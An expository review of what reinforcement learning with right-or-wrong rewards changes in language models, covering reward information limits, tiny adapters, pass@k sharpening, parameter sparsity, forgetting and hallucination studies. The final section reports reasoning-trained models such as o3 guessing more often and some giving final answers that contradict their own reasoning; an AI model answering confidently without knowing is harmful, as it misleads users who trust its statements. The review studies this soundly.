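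Rewards are slow at teaching a single fact. If the model gives "Lund" a probability of 0.001 as the chemist's birthplace, a page that states the birthplace supplies about 10 bits. One rewarded attempt at the question supplies 0.011 bits on average, so it would take almost 900 attempts to supply as much. A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested a similar case with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The results matched the theoretical prediction that the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to N under right-or-wrong rewards but stays constant when the model sees the number.

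This limit comes from the training method. Schulman and Thinking Machines note that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, and that an algorithm that also trained the model to predict its observations could extract more information from each rollout. Another blog post, *sft v rl* (2025), points out that rewarding every token separately would raise the limit in proportion to the rollout's length.

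### The gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates how much information pretraining and RL each provide for the same amount of computation. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

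For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. At one bit per rollout, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a rollout might need a million output tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour or more, which would lower the figure to a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training from such rewards than from pretraining.

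Ord warns that these are upper bounds on the information available, and that a model may learn much less from either method. Much of what makes text hard to predict, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is hardly worth learning. As a sanity check, Ord divides the storage size of GPT-4's weights by the number of its training tokens and gets about 3 bits per token, which agrees with the estimate for pretraining.

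That check is generous because it counts about 30 bits per weight. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, found that models could store about 2 bits per weight from synthetic facts. At that rate, GPT-4 could keep only about 0.2 bits per training token. That is still 2,000 times the per-token ceiling for a 10,000-token rollout and 200,000 times the ceiling for a million-token one.

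### How small can the update be?

If rewards supply so little information, a small change to the weights should be enough to hold what the model learns from them. Schulman and Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices. The width of these thinner matrices, called the rank, determines how many numbers training can adjust. The experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate search for the best step size at each rank.

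In supervised training on large sets of example answers, the low-rank adapters learned more slowly once they reached capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched training all the weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. The run on the MATH training set used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, one per rollout. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Its rewards therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits.

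Three million parameters could still hold many facts, about 6 million bits' worth at 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used a much smaller adapter, with 13 numbers. Each number scales a fixed random matrix, and the method applies the scaled matrices along the main directions of the model's existing weight matrices. Many layers share the same 13 numbers, so changing one alters the whole network. At 16 bits per number, the whole update takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

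Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems, trained a 13-parameter adapter for the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three passes with four rollouts per problem gave 90,000 rewards. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

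Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs a larger update because the model has to absorb every detail of an example solution, relevant or not. But their supervised runs used solutions written by others, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained similarly restricted adapters to match a stronger teacher token by token on text the student had written. On mathematics, this gave training rewards 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning. So a tiny update can also work with a rich training signal, and the important factor may be whether the model trains on its own text.

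The starting score of 76% differs from the 88.2% that Morris and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same GSM8K test in their table for harder mathematics. The caption attributes the untrained and fully trained results to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where the identical row of scores belongs to the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The table therefore seems to combine adapters for the instruction-tuned model with start and end points from the base model. This undermines a further claim, that 196 parameters retain 87% of the improvement from full training, because that improvement was measured on the base model.

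Scores also depend on the test set-up. vLLM's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a documentation page for model-running software, reports that the untrained model scores 72.9% on GSM8K when the prompt includes five worked examples. DeepBenchmark's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct*, which collects benchmark results, lists 91.6%. If the higher figure is right, training 13 parameters only raised the model to a score it could already reach in a different set-up. The experiment would then be weaker evidence of new mathematical ability, but this would help explain how the improvement fits into 26 bytes.

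The results may also not generalise far because the experiments covered only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models of similar size. Schulman and Thinking Machines had avoided Qwen2.5 in their own main runs because its pretraining included data that improved its mathematics.

Some of the same pattern appears outside mathematics. Zhu and colleagues compressed what Qwen3.5-4B gained from reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, database queries and general knowledge. For each area, they trained a teacher with rewards, trained a small adapter to imitate it, and rounded each of the adapter's 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits and kept 84 to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. The general-knowledge update took 3,710 bits, although its training questions came from a pool of 438,908 that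 included medical and legal exam questions.

These experiments show that much of the improvement on the rewarded tasks does not require many new facts. They don't show that ordinary training leaves facts unchanged, because it changes far more than 208 or 3,710 bits of the weights.

### How many corrections could the bits pay for?

Suppose correcting one false fact takes 10 to 20 bits. A birthday is one of 365 dates, which takes 8.5 bits to specify, and a birthplace chosen from 10,000 equally likely towns takes about 13. The update also has to single out the person. For comparison, each invented biography in a storage test in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contains about 47.6 bits across several attributes, not counting the name.

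A 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a more recent estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the total to about 25 billion. The table uses the lower figure.

| | Bits | Facts at 10 to 20 bits each |
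|---|---|---|
| 13-parameter update | 208 | 10 to 20 |
| Compressed general-knowledge update | 3,710 | about 190 to 370 |
| Rewards in the MATH run | up to 320,000 | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| Rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | up to 5.3 million | 265,000 to 530,000 |
| Storage in a 7-billion-parameter model | about 14 billion | 700 million to 1.4 billion |

A training run as large as R1-Zero's could correct only about one in 2,600 of the facts that a 7-billion-parameter model can store, even if every reward were used to correct facts. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so its share would be nearly a hundred times smaller. Both figures also assume the best case, in which the model succeeds on exactly half its attempts and the update stores all the information in the rewards.

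The assumed number of bits per fact is reasonable for missing facts and entrenched errors. It is too high for a latent fact, because much of the information is already in the weights. If the model gives the right answer a quarter of the time, confirming that answer takes only 2 bits.

More training would also increase the budget. A run with a thousand times as many rollouts as R1-Zero's could supply 5.3 billion bits, more than a third of the smaller model's storage. A shortage of bits would then no longer explain why false facts survived, and it would matter more which facts the bits were about.

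### Few bits, but aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning often works quickly, although we would expect it to train models very poorly if we judged only by how many bits its rewards carry. For example, Zeng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems to raise the average score of Mistral-Small-24B, a base model, from 27.6% to 49.6% on six mathematics tests.

The natural reply is that although a reward carries few bits, they are relevant to the task. Most of the information in pretraining is about predicting words that have little to do with solving a given problem. A reward carries information only about whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the training is meant to improve. If the base model is already close to solving such problems, a few thousand bits from rewards can improve its success rate more than billions of bits spread over everything people write about.

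This is a good explanation of the gains in mathematics, but it does not help with idle knowledge. In the remainder problem, if F stands for Fermat's true profession,

I(A; F | S) = 0

so once we know what the model wrote, the advantage carries no information at all about the profession. A million more problems of this kind would not change that. Better aim makes a reward more efficient by excluding information about everything else, including most of the facts that a model may have wrong.

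Ord suspects that models will gain less breadth as a result. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects their developers did not have in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, and Ord expects reinforcement learning to do much less of this. This is Ord's best guess about abilities in general.

### Small changes that reach many facts

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model's answers to factual questions. The limit applies to new information, and a model can answer more questions correctly by making better use of what it already stores.

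*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the example of choosing one of N finished models. The choice conveys at most log₂ N bits, so choosing among eight models conveys at most three. But it can greatly change the score, because one bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one. The information that makes the chosen model good was already in its weights.

A habit of recalling related facts before answering could work in the same way. Suppose a model stores 100 million facts but states only 70 million correctly when asked directly. If the new habit helped it recall a tenth of the other 30 million, it would answer 3 million more questions correctly. Storing those answers from scratch would take 30 to 60 million bits, but learning the habit might take only a few hundred. The cue to think step by step, which *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*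 found useful on trivia, is a few words long and works on many questions.

Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result, that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an adapter with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters could match the accuracy of a version trained by reinforcement learning, after learning to imitate that version on 100 mathematics problems. A model can't learn much new mathematics from a hundred problems, though it can learn how to approach them.

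Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such changes can carry over from mathematics to general knowledge. Their mathematics update takes 7,726 bits. On general-knowledge questions, they proved a lower bound on the updated model's accuracy that was 25.9 percentage points above the untrained model's score. Over the full pool of 438,908 questions, that would be about 114,000 extra right answers, or 0.07 bits of update for each, which is too little to contain those answers. Some of the improvement may come from learning to put answers in a box, which both the mathematics training and the general-knowledge checker required. Some may also come from better reasoning about the questions or better recall of stored facts. Separating these requires tests of recall itself, including experiments that reward it directly.

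A small change can do harm as widely as it can help. If training makes a model slightly more inclined to answer questions when it does not know the answer, the effect could appear on every such question. Learning this tendency would take no more bits than learning a useful habit.

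## What does training on mathematics and code change inside a model?

A short training run can nearly double a model's score on mathematics tests, even though rewards carry too few bits to teach it much new mathematics. One explanation is that the base model could already solve many of the problems but seldom did, and training makes it solve them more often, which researchers call sharpening. This explanation is about reasoning, but it also matters for facts. If training mostly makes better use of what a model already has, it would leave most of the model's mistaken beliefs in place.

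### Which problems can a model solve at all?

Ordinary accuracy can't test this claim, because it doesn't separate problems that a model rarely solves from those it never solves. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To reduce noise, they usually draw more than k answers per problem. If n is the number drawn and c the number that are right, then for one problem

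pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 128 answers are right, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is about 75%.

The ranking of two models can depend on k, the number of attempts each gets per problem. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never. The trained model does better with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts the base model will probably solve all ten, while the trained model can solve at most eight.

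| Answers per problem (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems at small k on all six benchmarks, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Results were similar for code and for problems with images, where the starting models were instruction-tuned.

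They also trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the results on those same problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |

After training, the model's accuracy more than quadrupled, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the starting model had missed.

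A model that gives hundreds of answers will sometimes get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models got right. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such grade-school problems, so luck explains little of its success.

The evidence that training reduces what a model can solve is weaker. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on a separate benchmark, the models trained with each one beat the base model at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. On that benchmark, trained models fell behind the base model only after longer training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would put the trained model ahead. Part of the deficit comes from the trained model's less varied output. When they made it sample more randomly, until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it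 did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model.

Two later studies found a similar imbalance. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that more questions went from solved to unsolved after training than from unsolved to solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, tested both models on 30 problems. Within 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. A difference of one problem means little, but the trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer run.

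By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k in Yue and colleagues' comparison. Those solutions contain text that the smaller model would not have produced by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can only select among the model's own attempts.

### Much of the early gain is formatting

Pass@k compares only models' answers. To study how a model changes inside, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as a line break. The researchers built one dictionary of 12,288 features from an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters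 and its later checkpoints, to follow the same features through 600 steps of training on mathematics.

Only about ten features changed much, and the changes were largest in the last layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Those that weakened related more to the content of the problem, such as the objects and units it mentions.

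The reward required a correct answer inside a specific pair of tags. By that standard, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When Du and colleagues accepted a right answer in any format, it rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within the margin of error. They then artificially strengthened the features in the untrained model that training had strengthened, and its accuracy by the strict standard reached 19.2%. Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers inside the required tags.

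In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues collected 29 grade-school problems from GSM8K that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. This is good evidence of sharpening on easy problems but weaker evidence of it on hard ones, because the untrained model already got these problems right in 23.5% of single attempts.

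Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect. The share of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly, in any format, rose from 30.0% before training to 40.8% at the end. The first 600 steps had barely changed this score, so most of the improvement probably came later.

Another way to test whether training adds new ability or improves the use of existing ability is to give an untrained model worked examples in the prompt. With a few examples, one untrained model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that the trained version reached without any. On harder problems from MATH, the examples raised the untrained model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained version's 61.4%.

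Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that arithmetic depends on. Switching them off in a trained model lowered its GSM8K score by 30 points. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 2. At least in this small model, arithmetic and factual recall seem to rely on largely separate features, so strengthening one need not affect the other.

### New procedures from old steps

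The best-known case against sharpening is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ProRL argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* describes the recipe as more steps, a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model used in the drift penalty. The practitioners had not tried this recipe, so their result is not evidence against it. *The Invisible Leash* shares four authors with ProRL, which suggests that at least some researchers consider the two findings compatible.

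It is hard to know whether an ordinary language model's solution is new or appeared in its pretraining text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of characters. The model first learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning on combinations of them then taught it to work out combinations it had never seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the same data word by word produced neither result. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that rewarding the model for applying single functions improved its performance on those functions but didn't teach it to combine them.

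Abdulsalam and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and a reward of 1 or 0 depended on the final letter and the output format. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens the model could write. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

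The model did so by merging steps. Under the two rules above, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", and the trained model learned to go directly from "bae" to "a". In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B the single steps for simplifying logic circuits by example, then trained it on circuit problems with reinforcement learning. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve step by step. Within 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them even with 1,024 attempts. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

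These results refute the strongest form of the sharpening claim, that training only makes complete solutions more frequent. But the problems were hard because of the length limit. The pretrained model had every rule it needed and lacked only the room to apply them one at a time. When the researchers varied the pretraining, the model reliably began to merge steps only if it had often seen several reductions in a row. Seeing the same number of isolated reductions was not enough.

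Sharpening is more likely when the base model already solves most of the test problems given enough attempts, and when training is short. Yuan and colleagues argue that the negative findings hold only for such problems. Training is more likely to extend what a model can solve when complete solutions are almost absent but their parts are familiar, and when the rewarded tasks require combining those parts. Hu and colleagues' survey reconciles the findings in a similar way, and *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes the gains on unfamiliar tasks to recombining familiar steps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) concludes that early training favours solutions the model already prefers and may narrow its range, while prolonged training can widen it.

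The two sides of this debate differ less about factual knowledge than it seems. A model that learns to combine steps can work out more from what it knows, such as which of two composers lived longer, given their birth and death dates. But if it has one of those dates wrong, its conclusion may be wrong too.

Training did eliminate some errors in the rewriting task. The model tried many invalid shortcuts, and GRPO made them rarer because they appeared more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. But the task tested these errors, since applying a false rule usually led to the wrong letter.

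### How much of the network changes?

If training mostly reuses what a model already has, we might expect it to leave most of the parameters unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters had not changed, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Some of the models had learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, but in the four that learned from their own fresh attempts, 68.5% to 86% of the parameters were unchanged.

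Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the researchers repeated a run and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they obtained almost the same model.

Most of the parameters did not change, but this does not show that the model's facts stayed the same. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and no one has shown that the facts are stored outside the parameters that changed. In R1-Zero, the 14% of parameters that changed amount to 94 billion of 671 billion, which is enough to alter many facts.

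Many of the "unchanged" parameters had also received changes too small for the number format to record. Most models store weights in bfloat16, which has only about two to three significant decimal digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning uses small steps, so most updates stay below this threshold. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a more precise format. The resulting models were equally good, but their updates were no longer sparse.

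*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing tendency easier to see. The weights that visibly changed overlapped less than chance would predict with the principal weights, those that contribute most to the main directions of each weight matrix. On this account, reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the structure that pretraining built. That would fit with old knowledge surviving, but the evidence is about weights, and any link to particular facts is a guess.

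### Why does the model forget so little?

Shenfeld and colleagues measured retention through the model's answers. They trained an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, once with right-or-wrong rewards and once by supervised training on example answers. They then gave it six unrelated tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. With reinforcement learning, scores on these tests stayed nearly the same as the new skill improved. Supervised training reached similar levels of the new skill only by substantially lowering those scores, and the drop was steepest when the new skill was mathematics.

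Changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly. Large shifts sometimes did no damage, and small ones sometimes did. A much better predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, and the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt x. The sum is zero if nothing has changed. In a small image-recognition experiment, the average of this quantity over the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, it explained 71%.

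The image experiment also shows why the two methods differ. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Under reinforcement learning, a network shown a 4 could earn the reward with whichever even digit it was already most likely to give. The supervised label might be 8, which required a larger change without improving accuracy. When the researchers chose the labels that required the least change, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In a further test on the chemistry questions, a method that learned only from the model's correct answers retained about as much as GRPO, so the benefit came from training on the model's own output rather than from penalties for wrong answers.

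Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a mathematical result. Of all the models that always answer a problem correctly, the closest to the original is the one that gives the original's correct answers in the same relative proportions. Closeness here is the KL divergence with the two models' roles swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well. They prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct solution that the model can represent.

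The result applies to the model that calls Fermat a monk in 75% of its solutions to a number theory problem. If the remark has no bearing on success, discarding the failed solutions leaves "monk" in 75% of the rest. Ideal training would therefore make the model right about the remainder but leave its belief about Fermat unchanged, whether that belief is true or false.

An update that changes the model little therefore preserves both old knowledge and old errors. This is a benefit on balance, because a random change is more likely to make a correct birthday wrong than to correct a wrong one. But it gives no reason to expect errors outside the task to disappear. In practice, training can still change beliefs that don't affect the reward, because of shared weights and chance. The divergence is averaged over prompts from the new task, so it can predict the overall amount of forgetting, but it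 doesn't show which beliefs changed.

None of these experiments tracked whether particular factual errors survived training. Shenfeld and colleagues relied on benchmark scores, which can hide changes that cancel out. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have kept every answer, or it may have corrected 50 errors and made 50 new ones. The claim that old errors persist is therefore an inference from how the training works. Testing it directly would mean listing facts that a base model gets wrong and asking about each one many times before and after training, because a single answer can change by chance.

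## Do models make more factual errors after training to reason?

Total scores on factual tests can show whether a model gives more wrong answers after training, but not which mistaken beliefs survive it. OpenAI (2025) published such scores in the system card, a safety report, for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI trained both models, like the earlier o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. On PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people, o3 gave more right answers than o1 and about twice as many wrong ones.

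### More right answers and more wrong ones

| | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The first two columns, accuracy and hallucination rate, come from the card. The third is the remainder after subtracting both from 100%. This assumes that both rates are shares of all questions, although the card describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the rates covered only attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, but on PersonQA their sum is well below that.

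On this reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If its other answers matched o1's, about 41% of its extra attempts were right, compared with 75% of o1's attempts. We would expect roughly this from a model that has begun to answer questions it is less sure of. The change is even clearer in Artificial Analysis' measure of guessing, which ignores right answers and rises from 30% for o1 to 80% for o3.

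OpenAI gave much the same explanation. It noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o1 already attempted nine in ten, so o3 had little room to attempt more, and the two models' scores are close.

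These figures compare two models that had both gone through reinforcement learning, so they don't measure its effect on a model that hasn't. The two may also differ in pretraining and in every later stage. Strong models don't have to guess this much. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on Artificial Analysis' 2026 test was 4%, far below 80%, although that test used different questions.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

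In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve reasoning models with counterparts that answer without long reasoning. They used SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier test, and had another model judge the answers. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. Four had imitated long example solutions before reinforcement learning. Three had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The other five had only imitated a stronger model's reasoning, a method called distillation.

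| Counterpart and reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Both stages | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | Both stages | 5.8% to 6.7% | 61.1% to 65.1% |
| GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | Both stages | 3.5% to 4.5% | 48.2% to 50.6% |
| GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both stages | 8.4% to 9.0% | 68.1% to 70.8% |
| MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Rewards only | 4.9% to 1.8% | 45.4% to 15.5% |
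| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 5.3% to 5.9% | 54.5% to 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | Rewards only | 9.7% to 5.9% | 64.1% to 58.5% |

The average over the two tests fell for all five distilled models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

The top four rows are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 row compares the same weights with and without thinking, so it measures the effect of thinking at answer time, not training. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with the finished chat model DeepSeek-V3 because the base model was too expensive to run. GLM-4-Z1-9B is also compared with a chat model, because its base model was never released. Only the GLM-4-32B row starts from a base model, but the two training stages and the use of thinking all change together,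 so their effects can't be separated.

The rows for models trained only with rewards come much closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because each compares the trained model with the one it started from. Forgetting is only one possible explanation for MiMo's 30-point loss on TriviaQA, and forgetting on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the small losses that Shenfeld and colleagues measured. Yao and colleagues found that these models often try lines of thought that differ in wording but repeat the same flaw. They also found final answers that did not match the reasoning before them. If a model names the right person in its reasoning and then gives someone else as its answer, it has not lost the fact.

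Yao and colleagues also argue against forgetting as an explanation based on how much the weights changed. That argument is weaker, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of a weight change predicts forgetting poorly. A better clue is Yao and colleagues' finding that the models trained in only one stage were badly calibrated.

The paper's title is about hallucination, but its tables report accuracy. When models can decline to answer, accuracy and the number of wrong answers can both rise. For example, o3 is more accurate than o1 on both of OpenAI's tests, but it gave twice as many wrong answers on one of them.

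### A case that reasoning training increases hallucination

Li and Ng (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six pairs of models and found much more hallucination on all three of their tests after training with reinforcement learning or on long example solutions. The tests were TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions; HalluQA, which asks questions in Chinese; and HaluEval-QA, which asks the model which of two answers to a question is correct. DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.0% on TruthfulQA, 59.1% on HalluQA and 70.6% on HaluEval-QA, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.2%, 51.1% and 51.8%.

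Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, went through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four are smaller models distilled from R1, and they include the most extreme results. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, compared with 38.4% for its counterpart. Guessing at random between the two candidate answers would score about 50%, so ignorance can't explain 11.6%. Either the model systematically chose the false candidate, or many of its answers were in a format the scoring did not accept.

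The paper's results also contain a counterexample. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o, a model without the same training to reason, on all three tests, scoring 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 56.0% against 53.1% on HalluQA and 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval-QA. However, these two models are no better matched than the other pairs.

To find the cause, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps, and they suspect that the outcome-based reward is responsible. The sample leaves out questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often thinking corrects a wrong answer.

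Li and Ng support their suspicion with three theorems about right-or-wrong rewards. The first concerns noise. If attempts succeed with probability p, the variance of the update, relative to the square of its average, is

(1 − p)/p

This value is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 99 when one in a hundred does, so training on hard questions is erratic. Under the second theorem, a model must keep its output varied to find rare right answers, and varied output means more hallucination. The theorem describes what successful exploration would require, but Yue and colleagues found that in practice reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied.

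The third theorem, the most relevant here, describes the entrenched error of Section 2. It explains why an old error would persist, but not why a new one would appear. All three theorems also concern questions used in training, whereas most of the facts in these tests are ones the training never uses.

Li and Ng then changed the reward. Their method splits the reasoning into sentences, checks each against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question, and raises or lowers that sentence's credit accordingly. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. Its score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. Ordinary GRPO on the same mixture scored lower on HaluEval-QA. This shows that a model can improve at mathematics without getting worse at factual judgement, though here the training included practice in the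 skill being tested.

### What would a fair comparison require?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set out a criterion for settling the matter. Call the change in reasoning ability ΔR and the change in factual reliability ΔF. Reasoning training does harm in the relevant sense if one specified change to a model produces both

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, which the experimenters must choose in advance. Everything else has to stay the same, including the starting model, the questions and the method of grading. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, and none met it. The comparison by Yao and colleagues fails because data, rewards and training methods vary together, and Li and Ng's new method fails because it trains reasoning and factuality at once. Yu and colleagues stress that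 this is a finding about how researchers designed and reported their studies. It is not evidence that the harm doesn't exist.

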